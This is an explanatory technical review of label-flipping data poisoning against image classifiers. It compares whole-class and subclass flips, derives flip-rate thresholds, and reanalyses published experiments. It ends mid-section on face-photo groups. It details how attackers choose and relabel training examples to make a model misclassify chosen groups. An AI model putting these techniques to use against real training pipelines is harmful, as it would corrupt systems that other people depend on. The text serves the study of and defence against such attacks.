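# Subclass and whole-class label flipping as data poisoning attacks on image classifiers

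## The two attacks and the terms used to compare them

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as car, bird or truck. Its developers collect pictures that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of this training data. In label flipping, one of its simplest forms, the attacker gives some pictures a wrong label but does not change the pictures themselves.

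A whole-class label flip targets every member of a class. For example, the attacker relabels cars of any kind as birds, and the trained classifier should then mistake any car for a bird. A subclass flip targets a group within the class that has no label of its own, such as green cars. The attacker relabels only the green cars, hoping that the classifier will misclassify them but still recognise red and white ones.

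### How a classifier learns from labels

CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs that researchers commonly use to test classifiers, is a convenient example. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten equal classes. Cars are one class, so 5,000 of the training images show cars, and about 30 of those cars are green. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) chose the green cars for an experiment on shared training in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, and later papers on poisoning have used the same example.

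Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the usual training procedure. A neural network takes in an image and puts out a probability for each class. What it puts out depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers that usually start at random values. At each step the procedure draws a random batch of training images, computes a loss (a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the labels) and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply:

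new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate sets the size of the shift. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training procedure does not check whether the label matches the image. If a green car is labelled "bird", the more confidently the network classifies it as a car, the lower the probability it gives to "bird". This increases the loss and pushes the parameters harder towards the wrong answer.

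Before computing its probabilities, the network turns each image into a list of numbers. Researchers call the space of these lists feature space, and in a trained network similar images lie close together in it. Green cars may form a cluster there even though no label mentions colour.

### Who can change a label

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders often use data from outsiders, who can leave corrupted data on the web for bots to collect or send it directly to the builders. In federated learning, where many devices train one shared model and send only their updates to a central server, each participant has complete control over the images and labels on its own device. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also identify open-source datasets and third-party data vendors as possible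 sources of corrupted data.

Some people control only the labels in a training set. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) gives crowd-sourced annotation as the ordinary case: a hired worker chooses the label for a photograph but cannot alter the photograph. The same holds for knowledge distillation, in which one model's outputs serve as the labels for training another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) treats control of labels as a separate capability. It also describes "clean-label" attackers, who are in the opposite position to a dishonest annotator because they can tamper with training images but must accept the labels others assign. As Goldblum and colleagues observe, flipping labels leaves no visible artefacts in the images, although anyone who compares an image with its flipped label can see the mismatch.

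### Two rules for changing labels

In a whole-class flip, the attacker picks a source class (car) and a target label (bird). The rule for changing labels depends only on the original label. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) writes such a rule as a function h from labels to labels. In its example with handwritten digits, h maps 0 to 3, 1 to 4, 2 to 7 and so on. In the car example, h(car) = bird, and h leaves the other nine labels unchanged. The attacker may flip only some of the 5,000 car labels, but chooses them without regard to the kind of car in each image.

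A subclass flip has to depend on the image as well as the label, because a rule based only on the label would treat red and green cars the same way. For example, the rule might change a car's label to "bird" if the car is green and leave it as "car" otherwise. CIFAR-10 does not record colour, so the attacker has to separate the green cars from the others. Jagielski and colleagues identify subclasses either by matching on extra annotations, such as car colour, or by clustering images in feature space.

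The local flip rate is the share of images in a given class or subclass that carry the wrong label, and it allows the two attacks to be compared on the same scale. If the attacker flips the labels of 15 of the 30 green cars, the local flip rate among green cars is 50%. Those 15 images are 0.3% of all cars and 0.03% of the training set. To reach a local flip rate of 50% across all cars, the attacker must flip 2,500 labels, or 5% of the training set.

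### Measuring what an attack does

Jagielski and colleagues define the attacked group with a filter function F, which equals 1 for every image in the group and 0 for every other image. Let f be the model that a training procedure produces from clean data and f′ the model that the same procedure produces from poisoned data, and let y be an image's true class. Two quantities then describe the attack:

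Target damage = P(f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1) − P(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1)

Collateral damage = P(f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0) − P(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0)

Target damage is the rise in error on the attacked group, and collateral damage is the rise in error on everything else. Both are estimated on test images that were not used in training, so an attack that only makes the network memorise the photographs with flipped labels causes no measured damage. The choice of F determines which type of damage an error adds to. For example, a red car misclassified as a bird adds to target damage if the attacked group is all cars, but to collateral damage if the group is only green cars.

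For a whole-class flip, target damage is the fall in the target class's recall, which is the share of that class's test images that the model assigns to it. If the attack targets all cars, for example, target damage is the fall in the recall of "car". *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) cites results on class-level flips as falls in recall. For a subclass flip that targets only green cars, the equivalent figure is available only if someone has marked the green cars in the test set.

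Target damage counts any wrong answer, but the attacker may want a particular one. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, as defined by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

Suppose a test set holds 100 green cars. The clean model misclassifies 10 of them. The poisoned model misclassifies 80, labeling 60 as "bird" and 20 as "truck". Target damage is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and attack success rate is 0.60. Target damage is higher here because it also counts the cars labeled "truck". If the poisoned model instead labeled all 100 as "bird", the success rate would be 1.00 but target damage only 0.90, because target damage subtracts the clean model's 10 errors.

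Papers sometimes define these terms differently. *(A)iSpy* (2026) uses attack success rate in the sense just given, but defines collateral damage as a loss of precision on images outside the attacked group. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. The paper's collateral damage figures are therefore not directly comparable with a rise in error.

A single definition now covers a whole range of attacks, according to how many images F takes in.

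| F(x) = 1 for | CIFAR-10 test images affected | Common research name |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen photograph | 1 | Targeted poisoning |
| Green cars | Perhaps 6, if as common as in training | Subpopulation attack or semantic backdoor |
| All cars | 1,000 | Label flipping from a source class to a target class |
| Every image | 10,000 | Availability attack |

Jagielski and colleagues identify the two ends of this range and place subpopulation attacks between them. At the far end, the term "collateral damage" no longer applies because the group includes every image. Along the range, the groups differ mostly in size. The one other difference is that the dataset's labels identify which images are cars but not which are green cars.

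### Changing labels or adding mislabelled images

Published experiments poison a training set either by changing the labels of existing examples or by adding new mislabeled ones, and the difference affects how to interpret their results. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes the first method. A list with one indicator per training example marks which labels the attacker flips, and the dataset stays the same size. In the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker can only add new images with wrong labels, and cannot change the developer's existing examples or know which ones they are. For CIFAR-10, they gave 25,000 of the training images to the developer and let the attacker draw from the other 25,000. NIST counts both inserting and modifying samples as control of training data.

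Changing a label replaces a correct example with a wrong one, whereas adding a mislabelled image leaves all the correct examples in place. If the training set has 30 green cars, changing 15 of their labels gives a local flip rate of 15/30, or 50%. Adding 15 mislabelled green cars instead gives 15/45, or 33%, and it takes 30 additions to reach 50%. An attacker who adds α wrong examples for every correct one reaches a local flip rate of α/(1 + α). Jagielski and colleagues report their attack sizes as values of α, so their α = 1 corresponds to a local flip rate of one half and their α = 2 to two thirds. Changing all 30 labels gives a local flip rate of 100%, which no number of additions can reach.

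### Random noise, availability attacks and triggers

Ordinary datasets contain accidental labeling errors, which are spread thin if they occur at random. If 3% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong at random, 1,500 in all, about 150 cars would be mislabeled. Roughly 17 of those would be labeled "bird", and on average one of the 150 would be a green car. Flipping the labels of 15 green cars would mislabel about 15 times as many of them with a hundredth of the errors. Attackers can also choose training points at random and change their labels, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes.

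Honest mistakes are not always random, though. An annotator who consistently misread one sort of image would, without intending harm, produce the same training set as a subclass flip, and the same model.

Random flipping falls under what NIST calls availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs until it is of little use. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an example on handwritten digits. At a poisoning rate of 20%, accuracy fell by about seven percentage points for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and by less than one point for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The paper describes the attack as indiscriminate, and overall accuracy is a sensible measure of its effect. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an attack on one group, because the attacker wants the model to keep working on most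 inputs.

A backdoor, in the usual sense, involves a trigger, which is a pattern that the attacker must add to an image at test time to cause the error. Goldblum and colleagues recount an early case in which a small yellow sticker made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the sign. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, distinguishes backdoors from label flipping by this hidden trigger. Neither a whole-class flip nor a subclass flip needs a trigger, so an unaltered photograph of a green car can cause the error even if the person who took it is unaware of the attack.

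An attack that changes only labels can still use a trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* examines FLIP, which installs a trigger-based backdoor purely by changing labels. In one case, meant to make the model classify trucks with the trigger as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on truck images and 1,209 assigned the label "deer". These flips look much like a partial whole-class flip from truck to deer, but the attacker still has to add the trigger at test time.

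### Other names for a subclass flip

Researchers mostly discuss subclass flips as "semantic backdoors" or "subpopulation attacks", but neither term is an exact match. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use "semantic backdoor" for an attack that makes a model assign a chosen label to digitally unmodified images with a certain feature. The feature may occur naturally, like a car's colour, or be something only the attacker brings to the scene, such as a special hat. The hat works as a trigger, so only attacks that use natural features correspond to subclass flips. Their definition also does not specify how the attacker creates the error, and their own method changes labels and also manipulates the shared model directly.

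Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close together under some distance measure. The set need not match a category a person would name. By default, the attacker wants any wrong answer, not a particular one, and some versions of the attack alter the images after flipping the labels. The researchers also require the damage to extend to members of the subpopulation that the attacker has never seen.

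Later papers use "semantic" differently. Nguyen and colleagues classify whole-class flips, such as relabelling every dog as a cat, as semantic backdoors, along with the green cars. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) applies "semantic" to realistic details added to a picture by an image-editing model, such as black sunglasses on a face, which are triggers in the ordinary sense. A reported success rate for a "semantic backdoor" may therefore refer to a narrow subclass, an entire class or an edited image, and readers need to check the experimental set-up to tell which.

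## How flipping a whole class changes what the model predicts

When an attacker relabels some of the 5,000 car images in the training set as birds, the set holds two labels for the same kind of picture. Which label the classifier learns depends mostly on the local flip rate, the fraction of similar images that were relabelled. An idealised learner predicts the majority label, so the flips don't change its prediction for a clear photograph of a car until that rate passes one half. Real networks deviate from this rule, mainly because they can memorise individual wrong labels.

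### The threshold for an ideal learner

Suppose a learner has unlimited data, knows exactly how probable each label is for each image, and always answers with the most probable one. Let p_s be the probability, in clean data, that an image belongs to the source class, and p_t the probability that it belongs to the target class. The attacker flips a randomly chosen fraction r of the source labels. The source label keeps a probability of (1 − r)·p_s, and the target label rises to p_t + r·p_s. The learner switches to the target label when

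p_t + r·p_s > (1 − r)·p_s

Collecting the terms in r gives 2r·p_s > p_s − p_t, and dividing by 2p_s gives the threshold:

r > ½(1 − p_t/p_s)

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derive the same comparison for flips whose rate varies from image to image.

For an image that is clearly a car, p_s = 1 and p_t = 0, so the threshold is one half and the attacker must flip 2,501 of the 5,000 labels. An attacker who can only add mislabelled cars needs 5,001 of them. For a blurred image that is a car with probability 0.7 and a bird with probability 0.3, the threshold is ½(1 − 0.3/0.7), or about 0.29, which takes 1,429 flips. As the flip rate rises, the model therefore misclassifies the ambiguous cars first, then all the clear ones together once the rate passes one half.

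The rule applies only when no third class is more probable than both the original class and the attacker's chosen class. Suppose an attacker flips "car" labels to "bird", and an image has probabilities of 0.5 for car, 0.4 for truck and 0.1 for bird. Once the flip rate passes 20%, the probability of "car" drops below 0.4 and the model predicts "truck". "Bird" overtakes "truck" only above 60%. Between those two rates, the flips cause target damage on this image but do not produce the attacker's intended prediction.

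The attacker also needs the fewest flips when they all go to a single target label. If the flipped cars were spread evenly over all nine wrong classes, each wrong label would gain only r/9, and "car" would stay ahead until r reached 90%. Oyen and colleagues give the general threshold as s/(s + 1), where s is the number of wrong labels that share the flips. They also trained a small neural network on artificial two-dimensional data. With a single wrong label per class, its accuracy collapsed at a flip rate of about one half, which matches the formula.

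### Memorising the wrong labels

A network trained with cross-entropy behaves like the ideal learner as long as it cannot tell one car from another. If 30% of car labels are flipped to "bird", the average loss on cars is lowest, at 0.61, when the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to "car" and 0.3 to "bird". Assigning 0.99 and 0.01 instead would raise the average loss to 1.39. The flips therefore make the network less confident, but it still predicts "car".

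A large network can lower the loss further by learning to tell the mislabelled photographs from the rest and fitting each label as given. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) moved 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes to one partner class per class, then trained a small vision transformer, a common type of image network, on the altered data. After 40 epochs, the network reproduced the wrong labels for between 99.3% and 100% of 2,000 mislabelled training images.

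Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, claim that a network with enough capacity to fit every label will assign new images of class i to class j exactly as often as the training labels do. If 40% of training cars were labelled "bird", the network would call 40% of new cars birds. That share would rise in proportion to the share of flipped labels, with no jump at one half. One way to picture this is that a new car takes its label from the training cars nearest to it in feature space, and four in ten of those are labelled "bird".

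The two accounts predict very different results, and an experiment by Oyen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison. They flipped labels in every class to the most similar-looking class, then trained networks with four methods designed to handle wrong labels.

| Local flip rate | Clear images still recognised by an ideal learner | Images still recognised under the claim of Chen and colleagues | Test accuracy measured by Oyen and colleagues |
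|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 86–91% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 57–83% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 12–23% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 5–11% |

The measured accuracy is closer to the ideal learner's sudden switch than to a proportional decline, although the weakest method had already fallen to the proportional figure when 40% of the labels were flipped. The choice of training methods probably explains part of this. These methods discount labels that disagree with the prevailing pattern, which protects the model while most labels are correct. Once more than half are flipped, the methods discount the correct labels instead, which would explain why accuracy with 60% of the labels flipped fell well below the 40% that plain memorisation predicts.

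Below the threshold, an attacker may also be unable to predict which cars the model will misclassify. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still made substantially different predictions on new images, depending on their initial parameters. If flipped car labels have the same effect, two models trained on the same poisoned data from different initial parameters would misclassify different cars.

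All these predictions assume that the attacker picks cars at random. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) found that carefully selected flips lowered overall accuracy more than the same number of random ones. Their attacker could read the model's parameters throughout training and wanted to damage the whole model, so the effect may differ in size for an attack on one class.

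### Stopping training early

Developers often hold back part of their data as a validation set and stop training when accuracy on it no longer improves. This practice, called early stopping, would weaken the effect of a whole-class flip if networks learned the majority label first and the exceptions later.

Simple networks seem to learn in that order. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed small, fully connected networks through training. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the networks at epoch 5 still predicted the true class for about 96% of the mislabelled training examples and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. Test accuracy had peaked earlier, between epochs 3 and 6.

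The wrong labels in that experiment, however, must have been spread across several classes, because even with 80% of labels corrupted, the networks at epoch 5 predicted the true class for 83% of the mislabelled examples. If 80% of cars were labelled "bird", a network would first learn to classify cars as birds, and stopping training early would preserve that error.

The order in which a network learns labels also depends on how it is trained. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones when each training step used the entire dataset. The main experiments used arithmetic problems, but the same order appeared in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The result shows that networks don't always learn the majority label first, though it may not hold for CIFAR-10, because image classifiers usually train on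 small random batches.

For large networks, stopping early may make little difference. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to separate cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. They included 1,400 cars with random labels, which a network could fit only by memorising them. Small and shallow networks became worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks performed best after memorising every car. The pattern was the same when the cats and dogs themselves had random labels. This counts against a strict reading of the claim by Chen and colleagues, because it suggests that a large network can confine a memorised label to the image it came with. But these labels were random, whereas flips from car to bird all push a network in the same direction.

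Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested early stopping on CIFAR-10 with random and class-dependent wrong labels. When the wrong labels were random, early stopping raised the accuracy of a network trained with cross-entropy from 37.2% to 63.7% on clean test images. When they depended on the class, accuracy was 83.6% with early stopping and 84.5% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

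In both comparisons the validation labels were correct. If the validation set comes from the same poisoned source, a model can score higher by misclassifying a class once more than half of that class's labels are flipped. With 60% of the cars mislabelled as birds, a model that calls every car a bird scores 60% on the validation cars, while one that recognises every car scores 40%. Toner and Storkey call label noise "class-preserving" if the correct label is still the most probable one for every image. In their experiments, early stopping worked as well with a contaminated validation set as with a clean one until this condition failed, and then the results immediately diverged.

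### Flips between similar classes

Label noise is called asymmetric when the wrong label depends on the true class. Researchers usually test it on CIFAR-10 with one fixed set of flips: truck to car, bird to airplane, deer to horse, and cat and dog to each other. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) uses these flips to compare loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels. At a flip rate of 40%, a model trained with a leading earlier loss ended training at 79.43% accuracy, and one trained with the paper's method did better.

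That figure averages over ten classes, five of which contain no flips. If the network recognised 90% of the images in those five classes (a round number for illustration), it recognised about 69% in the other five. This again falls between what an ideal learner would achieve, close to 90%, and the 54% expected from proportional memorisation.

Unlike the standard pairs, a flip from car to bird does not resemble an honest mistake. This matters because the threshold depends on p_t/p_s. Many more photographs could pass for either a car or a truck than for either a car or a bird, so an attacker would find more cars with a threshold below one half by choosing "truck" as the target label instead of "bird".

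Memorisation of wrong labels is also harder to detect when the confused classes are similar. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks at first learn correctly labelled examples faster than wrongly labelled ones if the errors are random, but that the two are harder to tell apart if the errors are asymmetric. The paper also reports that on ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with real labelling errors between easily confused species, test accuracy was still at its peak when training ended, without the late decline that random errors cause.

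Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of bad data from a trained model, gives a rough idea of how many labels must be flipped. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) confuses cat and dog labels in CIFAR-10, normally on 5,000 images, the size of one class. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) repeated the test and had to corrupt 10% of the training data to get clear effects, although 1% was enough in its other experiments. That 10% is again 5,000 images, or half of all the cats and dogs. At 1%, only one cat or dog in twenty would have a wrong label, and both the ideal learner and the memorising network would give few wrong answers.

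### Unequal classes and the "Poisoned Acoustics" result

CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, but many real datasets have a few large classes and several small ones. This imbalance changes the threshold, because p_s and p_t depend on how common each class is as well as what the image looks like. When the target class is much larger than the source class, p_t is already higher relative to p_s for an ambiguous image, so fewer flips are needed to change the prediction.

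Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, used such a dataset, containing about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%, or about 260. When Dahme relabelled 48 of the truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars, the trained model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. The model converts each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how the strength of each frequency changes over time, and feeds it to a small convolutional network of the kind used for photographs, so the threshold rule should apply in the same way.

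The training set had only about 182 trucks, so 48 flips give a local flip rate of about 26%. Neither the ideal learner with clear examples nor proportional memorisation would produce a 96% success rate from that. Class imbalance can explain some of the gap. Cars outnumber trucks by 31 to 1, so an ideal learner would predict "truck" only if a recording sounded at least 31 times more typical of a truck than of a car. Flipping 26% of the truck labels raises that threshold to about 66 times. The attack would change the prediction only for recordings between those two values, so nearly every truck would have to fall there to produce the reported result.

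The reported accuracy also does not show whether the clean model recognised trucks. According to Dahme, that model classified approximately none of them as cars. If it classified them correctly, losing 96% of them to the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy instead stayed at 87.6%, which Dahme attributes to the small size of the class and normal variation between training runs. But the clean model may have recognised few trucks, perhaps mistaking them for buses. In that case the attack replaced one wrong answer with another, giving a high attack success rate with little target damage. Dahme does not report the clean model's truck recall, and a model that always answered "car" would score 84.4%.

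The test set was also small. A related run in the same paper gives a success rate of 94.87%, which matches 37 out of 39 trucks, so each recording changes the rate by more than two and a half percentage points. The attack also did not grow stronger with more flips. Doubling them to 96, just over half of the training trucks, left the success rate at 94.9%. The paper lists 192 flips for its largest attack, more than the roughly 182 trucks available for training.

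*Poisoned Acoustics* is therefore weak evidence that flipping a quarter of a class's labels is enough to ruin the model's predictions for that class. But it does show why the percentage of labels flipped across the whole dataset is a misleading measure of an attack. In CIFAR-10, flipping 0.5% of the labels means flipping 250, which is 5% of the car labels if all of them are cars. Matching the flip rate within the targeted class in Dahme's experiment would take about 1,300 flips.

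### Flipping every label

If the attacker flips all 5,000 car labels to "bird", no training image is labelled "car", and "bird" covers 10,000 images, half of them cars. The labels no longer conflict, so the network can fit them without memorising exceptions, by learning that "bird" includes two kinds of object. The threshold rule and the claim by Chen and colleagues now give the same prediction, that the model will call new cars birds, apart from the few it cannot distinguish from some other class. The network also has no training examples that teach it to answer "car", so an unusual truck that the clean model mistook for a car will probably be classified as a truck or a bird.

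*DART* (2024), a study of learning without a central server, describes an attack of this type on handwritten digits, in which every 7 in the training data is labelled 4. The stated aim is for the model to classify all 7s as 4s and the other digits normally, but this is not a measured result. Flipping a whole class is also rarer than it looks in shared training, because a participant who flips all its car labels may still leave most of the cars in the system correctly labelled.

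Removing a class has a different effect from relabelling it. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) made a CIFAR-10 network forget the car class. The network then classified most cars as "truck" and a small portion as "ship", and it classified the remaining classes as well as before. Without any labels for cars, it assigned them to the classes they most resembled. An attacker who only deleted the car images would probably get the same result, so getting cars classified as something as unlike them as "bird" depends on the 5,000 wrong labels.

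### Earlier work on class-oriented poisoning

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) was an early paper to treat damage to a chosen class as the goal of an attack. Earlier attacks mostly tried to lower overall accuracy or change the prediction for one particular image. The paper describes two alternatives. One makes the model assign nearly every image to a single "supplanter" class. The other ruins the model's performance on a "victim" class while preserving its performance on the rest. A whole-class flip has this second aim when the attacker does not care which wrong class the model predicts.

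Besides flipping labels, their method alters the images and uses them to update a network that has already been trained. They also tried relabelling alone for the first goal, but it neither lowered overall accuracy much nor drew predictions towards the supplanter class. That result is weak evidence about flipping cars to birds, because an attacker who wants every image to receive one label has to overcome the correct labels of nine classes at once, and a well-trained network has already learned them.

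## How flipping a subclass changes what the model predicts

The threshold of one half also applies to a group within a class, as long as the network distinguishes that group from the rest of the class. The CIFAR-10 training set has about 30 green cars. If an attacker relabels 16 of them as birds, the flip rate among green cars is about 53%. An ideal learner that judges green cars separately will then classify a new one as a bird. Those 16 labels are 0.3% of all car labels, far too few to change the prediction for cars in general.

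### Telling the group apart from its class

A network that cannot tell green cars from other cars must make the same prediction for all of them. Because the 4,970 other cars are labelled correctly, its loss is lowest when it assigns every car a probability of 0.3% for "bird", so it still classifies the green ones as cars.

Training favours separating green cars from other cars. If the network makes the same prediction for every car, the total cross-entropy loss on the 5,000 training images is about 108. If it learns to recognise green cars and gives them a 53% probability of "bird", while staying certain about the other cars, the total falls to about 21. But it could lower the loss further by memorising the 16 mislabelled photographs individually, which might have little effect on its predictions for new green cars. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a network will learn the colour.

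Separation can also be partial. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the 30 green cars from n others, such as turquoise ones. The 16 flips then give a local flip rate of 16/(30 + n). Two extra cars are enough to bring this down to one half, so the flipped labels lose their majority, which protects the green cars. An attacker who flips all 30 green cars keeps the majority until n reaches 30, but the model then misclassifies the turquoise cars too, which counts as collateral damage.

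Jagielski and colleagues likewise attribute the target damage in their own attack to the flipped labels, and the low collateral damage to choosing a group that the network can separate from other images. They also expect groups near a decision boundary, where the model's confidence is low, to be easier to attack. This agrees with the threshold formula, which gives a lower threshold for images that already resemble the target class.

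The evidence for green cars in particular is limited. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave their attacker 27 of the 30 images and tested the attack on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three. Because those versions all show the same three cars, a high success rate on them may not hold for green cars in general. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried cars with racing stripes (21 images) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12 images). The attack worked better with the striped wall than with green paint, despite using fewer images. The researchers suspect that green cars were closer to the other participants' training images, so later training overwrote the attack more easily. That would fit the separability condition, although their attack also manipulated the shared model directly.

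### The subpopulation attack as an experiment

Jagielski and colleagues tested many more groups. They used annotations to choose groups only for face photographs and census records, so all their CIFAR-10 results are for groups found by clustering.

To form the clusters, the attacker trains a network on its own 25,000 images and records the list of numbers that one layer computes for each image. A standard statistical method compresses each list to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the images into 100 clusters, assigning each image to the cluster with the nearest centre. In the face dataset, one cluster was mostly older white men. A CIFAR-10 cluster may contain more than one class, so it is not always a subclass like "green cars".

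The attacker then draws images of the chosen group from its own pool and adds them to the training set with a wrong label. The experiments use α = 0.5, 1 and 2, which correspond to local flip rates of one third, one half and two thirds. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of which models are most susceptible, instead defines the label-flipping version as changing the labels of existing training examples.

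All the added images carry the same wrong label, and Jagielski and colleagues choose the label with the highest loss. The clean model gives such a label a low probability, whereas the threshold formula favours a label that the images already resemble. But a high loss also means that each added image changes the parameters more during training.

The researchers trained a model on the combined data and measured the target damage on test images from the attacked cluster. They reported the damage for the worst-hit cluster and the average damage over the worst five and worst ten.

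### Damage on CIFAR-10

The experiment used a small convolutional network trained from scratch, which reached 80.3% accuracy on clean data, and VGG-16, a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned all of VGG-16's layers on CIFAR-10, and it reached 86.3%.

| Network | Clusters | Target damage at a local flip rate of 1/3 | At 1/2 | At 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Worst one | 23.6% | 34.8% | 53.5% |
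| Small network | Mean of worst five | 16.3% | 32.7% | 48.0% |
| Small network | Mean of worst ten | 13.6% | 29.7% | 41.8% |
| Fine-tuned VGG-16 | Worst one | 42.6% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Fine-tuned VGG-16 | Mean of worst five | 29.4% | 61.6% | 62.7% |
| Fine-tuned VGG-16 | Mean of worst ten | 20.6% | 51.8% | 51.1% |

Both networks had lost accuracy at a local flip rate of one third, although an ideal learner would still recognise clear images at that rate. Perhaps the worst-hit clusters contained many ambiguous images, or the networks memorised some of the wrong labels and applied them to similar images. At two thirds, where an ideal learner would misclassify all clear images, both networks still classified some images in every cluster correctly.

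The larger network nevertheless shows signs of a threshold. Damage to it rose steeply between one third and one half, then barely changed when the attacker doubled the number of mislabelled images. If its worst cluster began at the network's average accuracy of 86.3%, damage of 74.2% would leave only about 12% of the images correctly classified, so accuracy could not fall much further. But average damage over five and ten clusters also levelled off, at lower values. Some images in a cluster may be too far from the mislabelled ones in the network's feature space for the flips to affect them. Damage to the small network was still rising at two thirds.

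These figures describe the most vulnerable of 100 clusters, and the paper gives no average over all of them. The most vulnerable cluster may also differ between flip rates. For the small network, it had about 127 training images. If the test set has the same proportions, only about 51 test images belong to that cluster, so each one changes the measured damage by two percentage points. Picking the highest of 100 noisy measurements tends to exaggerate the damage, so the averages over five or ten clusters are more reliable.

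The figures measure target damage, so they do not show how often the model predicted the attacker's label. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which an attack succeeds only if at least a set share of the group receives the chosen label. An attacker who wants the model to classify green cars as birds needs to meet this stricter definition, and target damage of 74% does not guarantee that.

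### Errors outside the attacked cluster

At a local flip rate of one half, the mean collateral damage for the worst five clusters was 1.4% with the small network and 1.3% with VGG-16. These percentages are small compared with the target damage, but they apply to almost the entire test set.

The attack raised the error rate far more inside the target cluster than outside it, but most of the new errors were outside. The five clusters attacked in the small network had about 121 training images on average, which suggests about 48 test images each. Target damage of 32.7% is therefore about 16 new errors inside the cluster, and collateral damage of 1.4% on the remaining 9,950 or so test images is about 139. For VGG-16, the same calculation gives about 45 new errors inside the cluster and 129 outside it.

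Some of those outside errors may be unrelated to the attack, since two models trained on the same clean data can differ slightly in accuracy. Other errors may come from images just outside a cluster's boundary. K-means puts every image in exactly one cluster, even where the images form no natural groups, so close neighbours can end up in different clusters.

### Groups that match the network's own features

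The attack did more damage when the attacker built the clusters from features that the network used for classification. Jagielski and colleagues compared clusters made from raw pixels with clusters made from successive layers of the small network. At a local flip rate of one half, damage averaged 18.7% for the worst five pixel-based clusters, compared with 32.7% for clusters from the last layer. The network can represent two images differently even when their pixels are similar, but it is likely to make the same prediction for images that are close together in its last layer.

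By contrast, results were similar with 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters, although some of the 400 clusters had no test images.

The attack became much weaker when the researchers clustered images using the features of a different model, ResNet-50, and then attacked the fine-tuned VGG-16. Damage to the worst cluster was 16.5%, 16.1% and 16.6% at the three flip rates, compared with 42.6%, 73.8% and 74.2% when the clusters came from the attacked model. Collateral damage was no more than 2%. The researchers conclude that knowing the network's architecture helps an attacker but isn't necessary.

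That conclusion may be too strong. It should matter whether a third or two thirds of the local labels are wrong, but here it made almost no difference. The average over the worst ten clusters was also within a percentage point of the worst one. This may be because each cluster contained a few images that were easy to flip and many that VGG-16 grouped with images elsewhere, or because some of the damage came from something other than the wrong labels. The experiment shows that mismatched clusters weaken the attack, but it is less clear how much damage the flips still caused.

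### Groups defined by age and race

The face experiments are closer to the green-car example because people can name the attacked groups. Jagielski and colleagues trained a model to classify gender on 7,000 photographs from UTKFace, a dataset that also records age and race. They defined each group by race and one of four age ranges. For the model, they retrained only the last layer of VGG-16. Its accuracy without poisoning was 84.6%.

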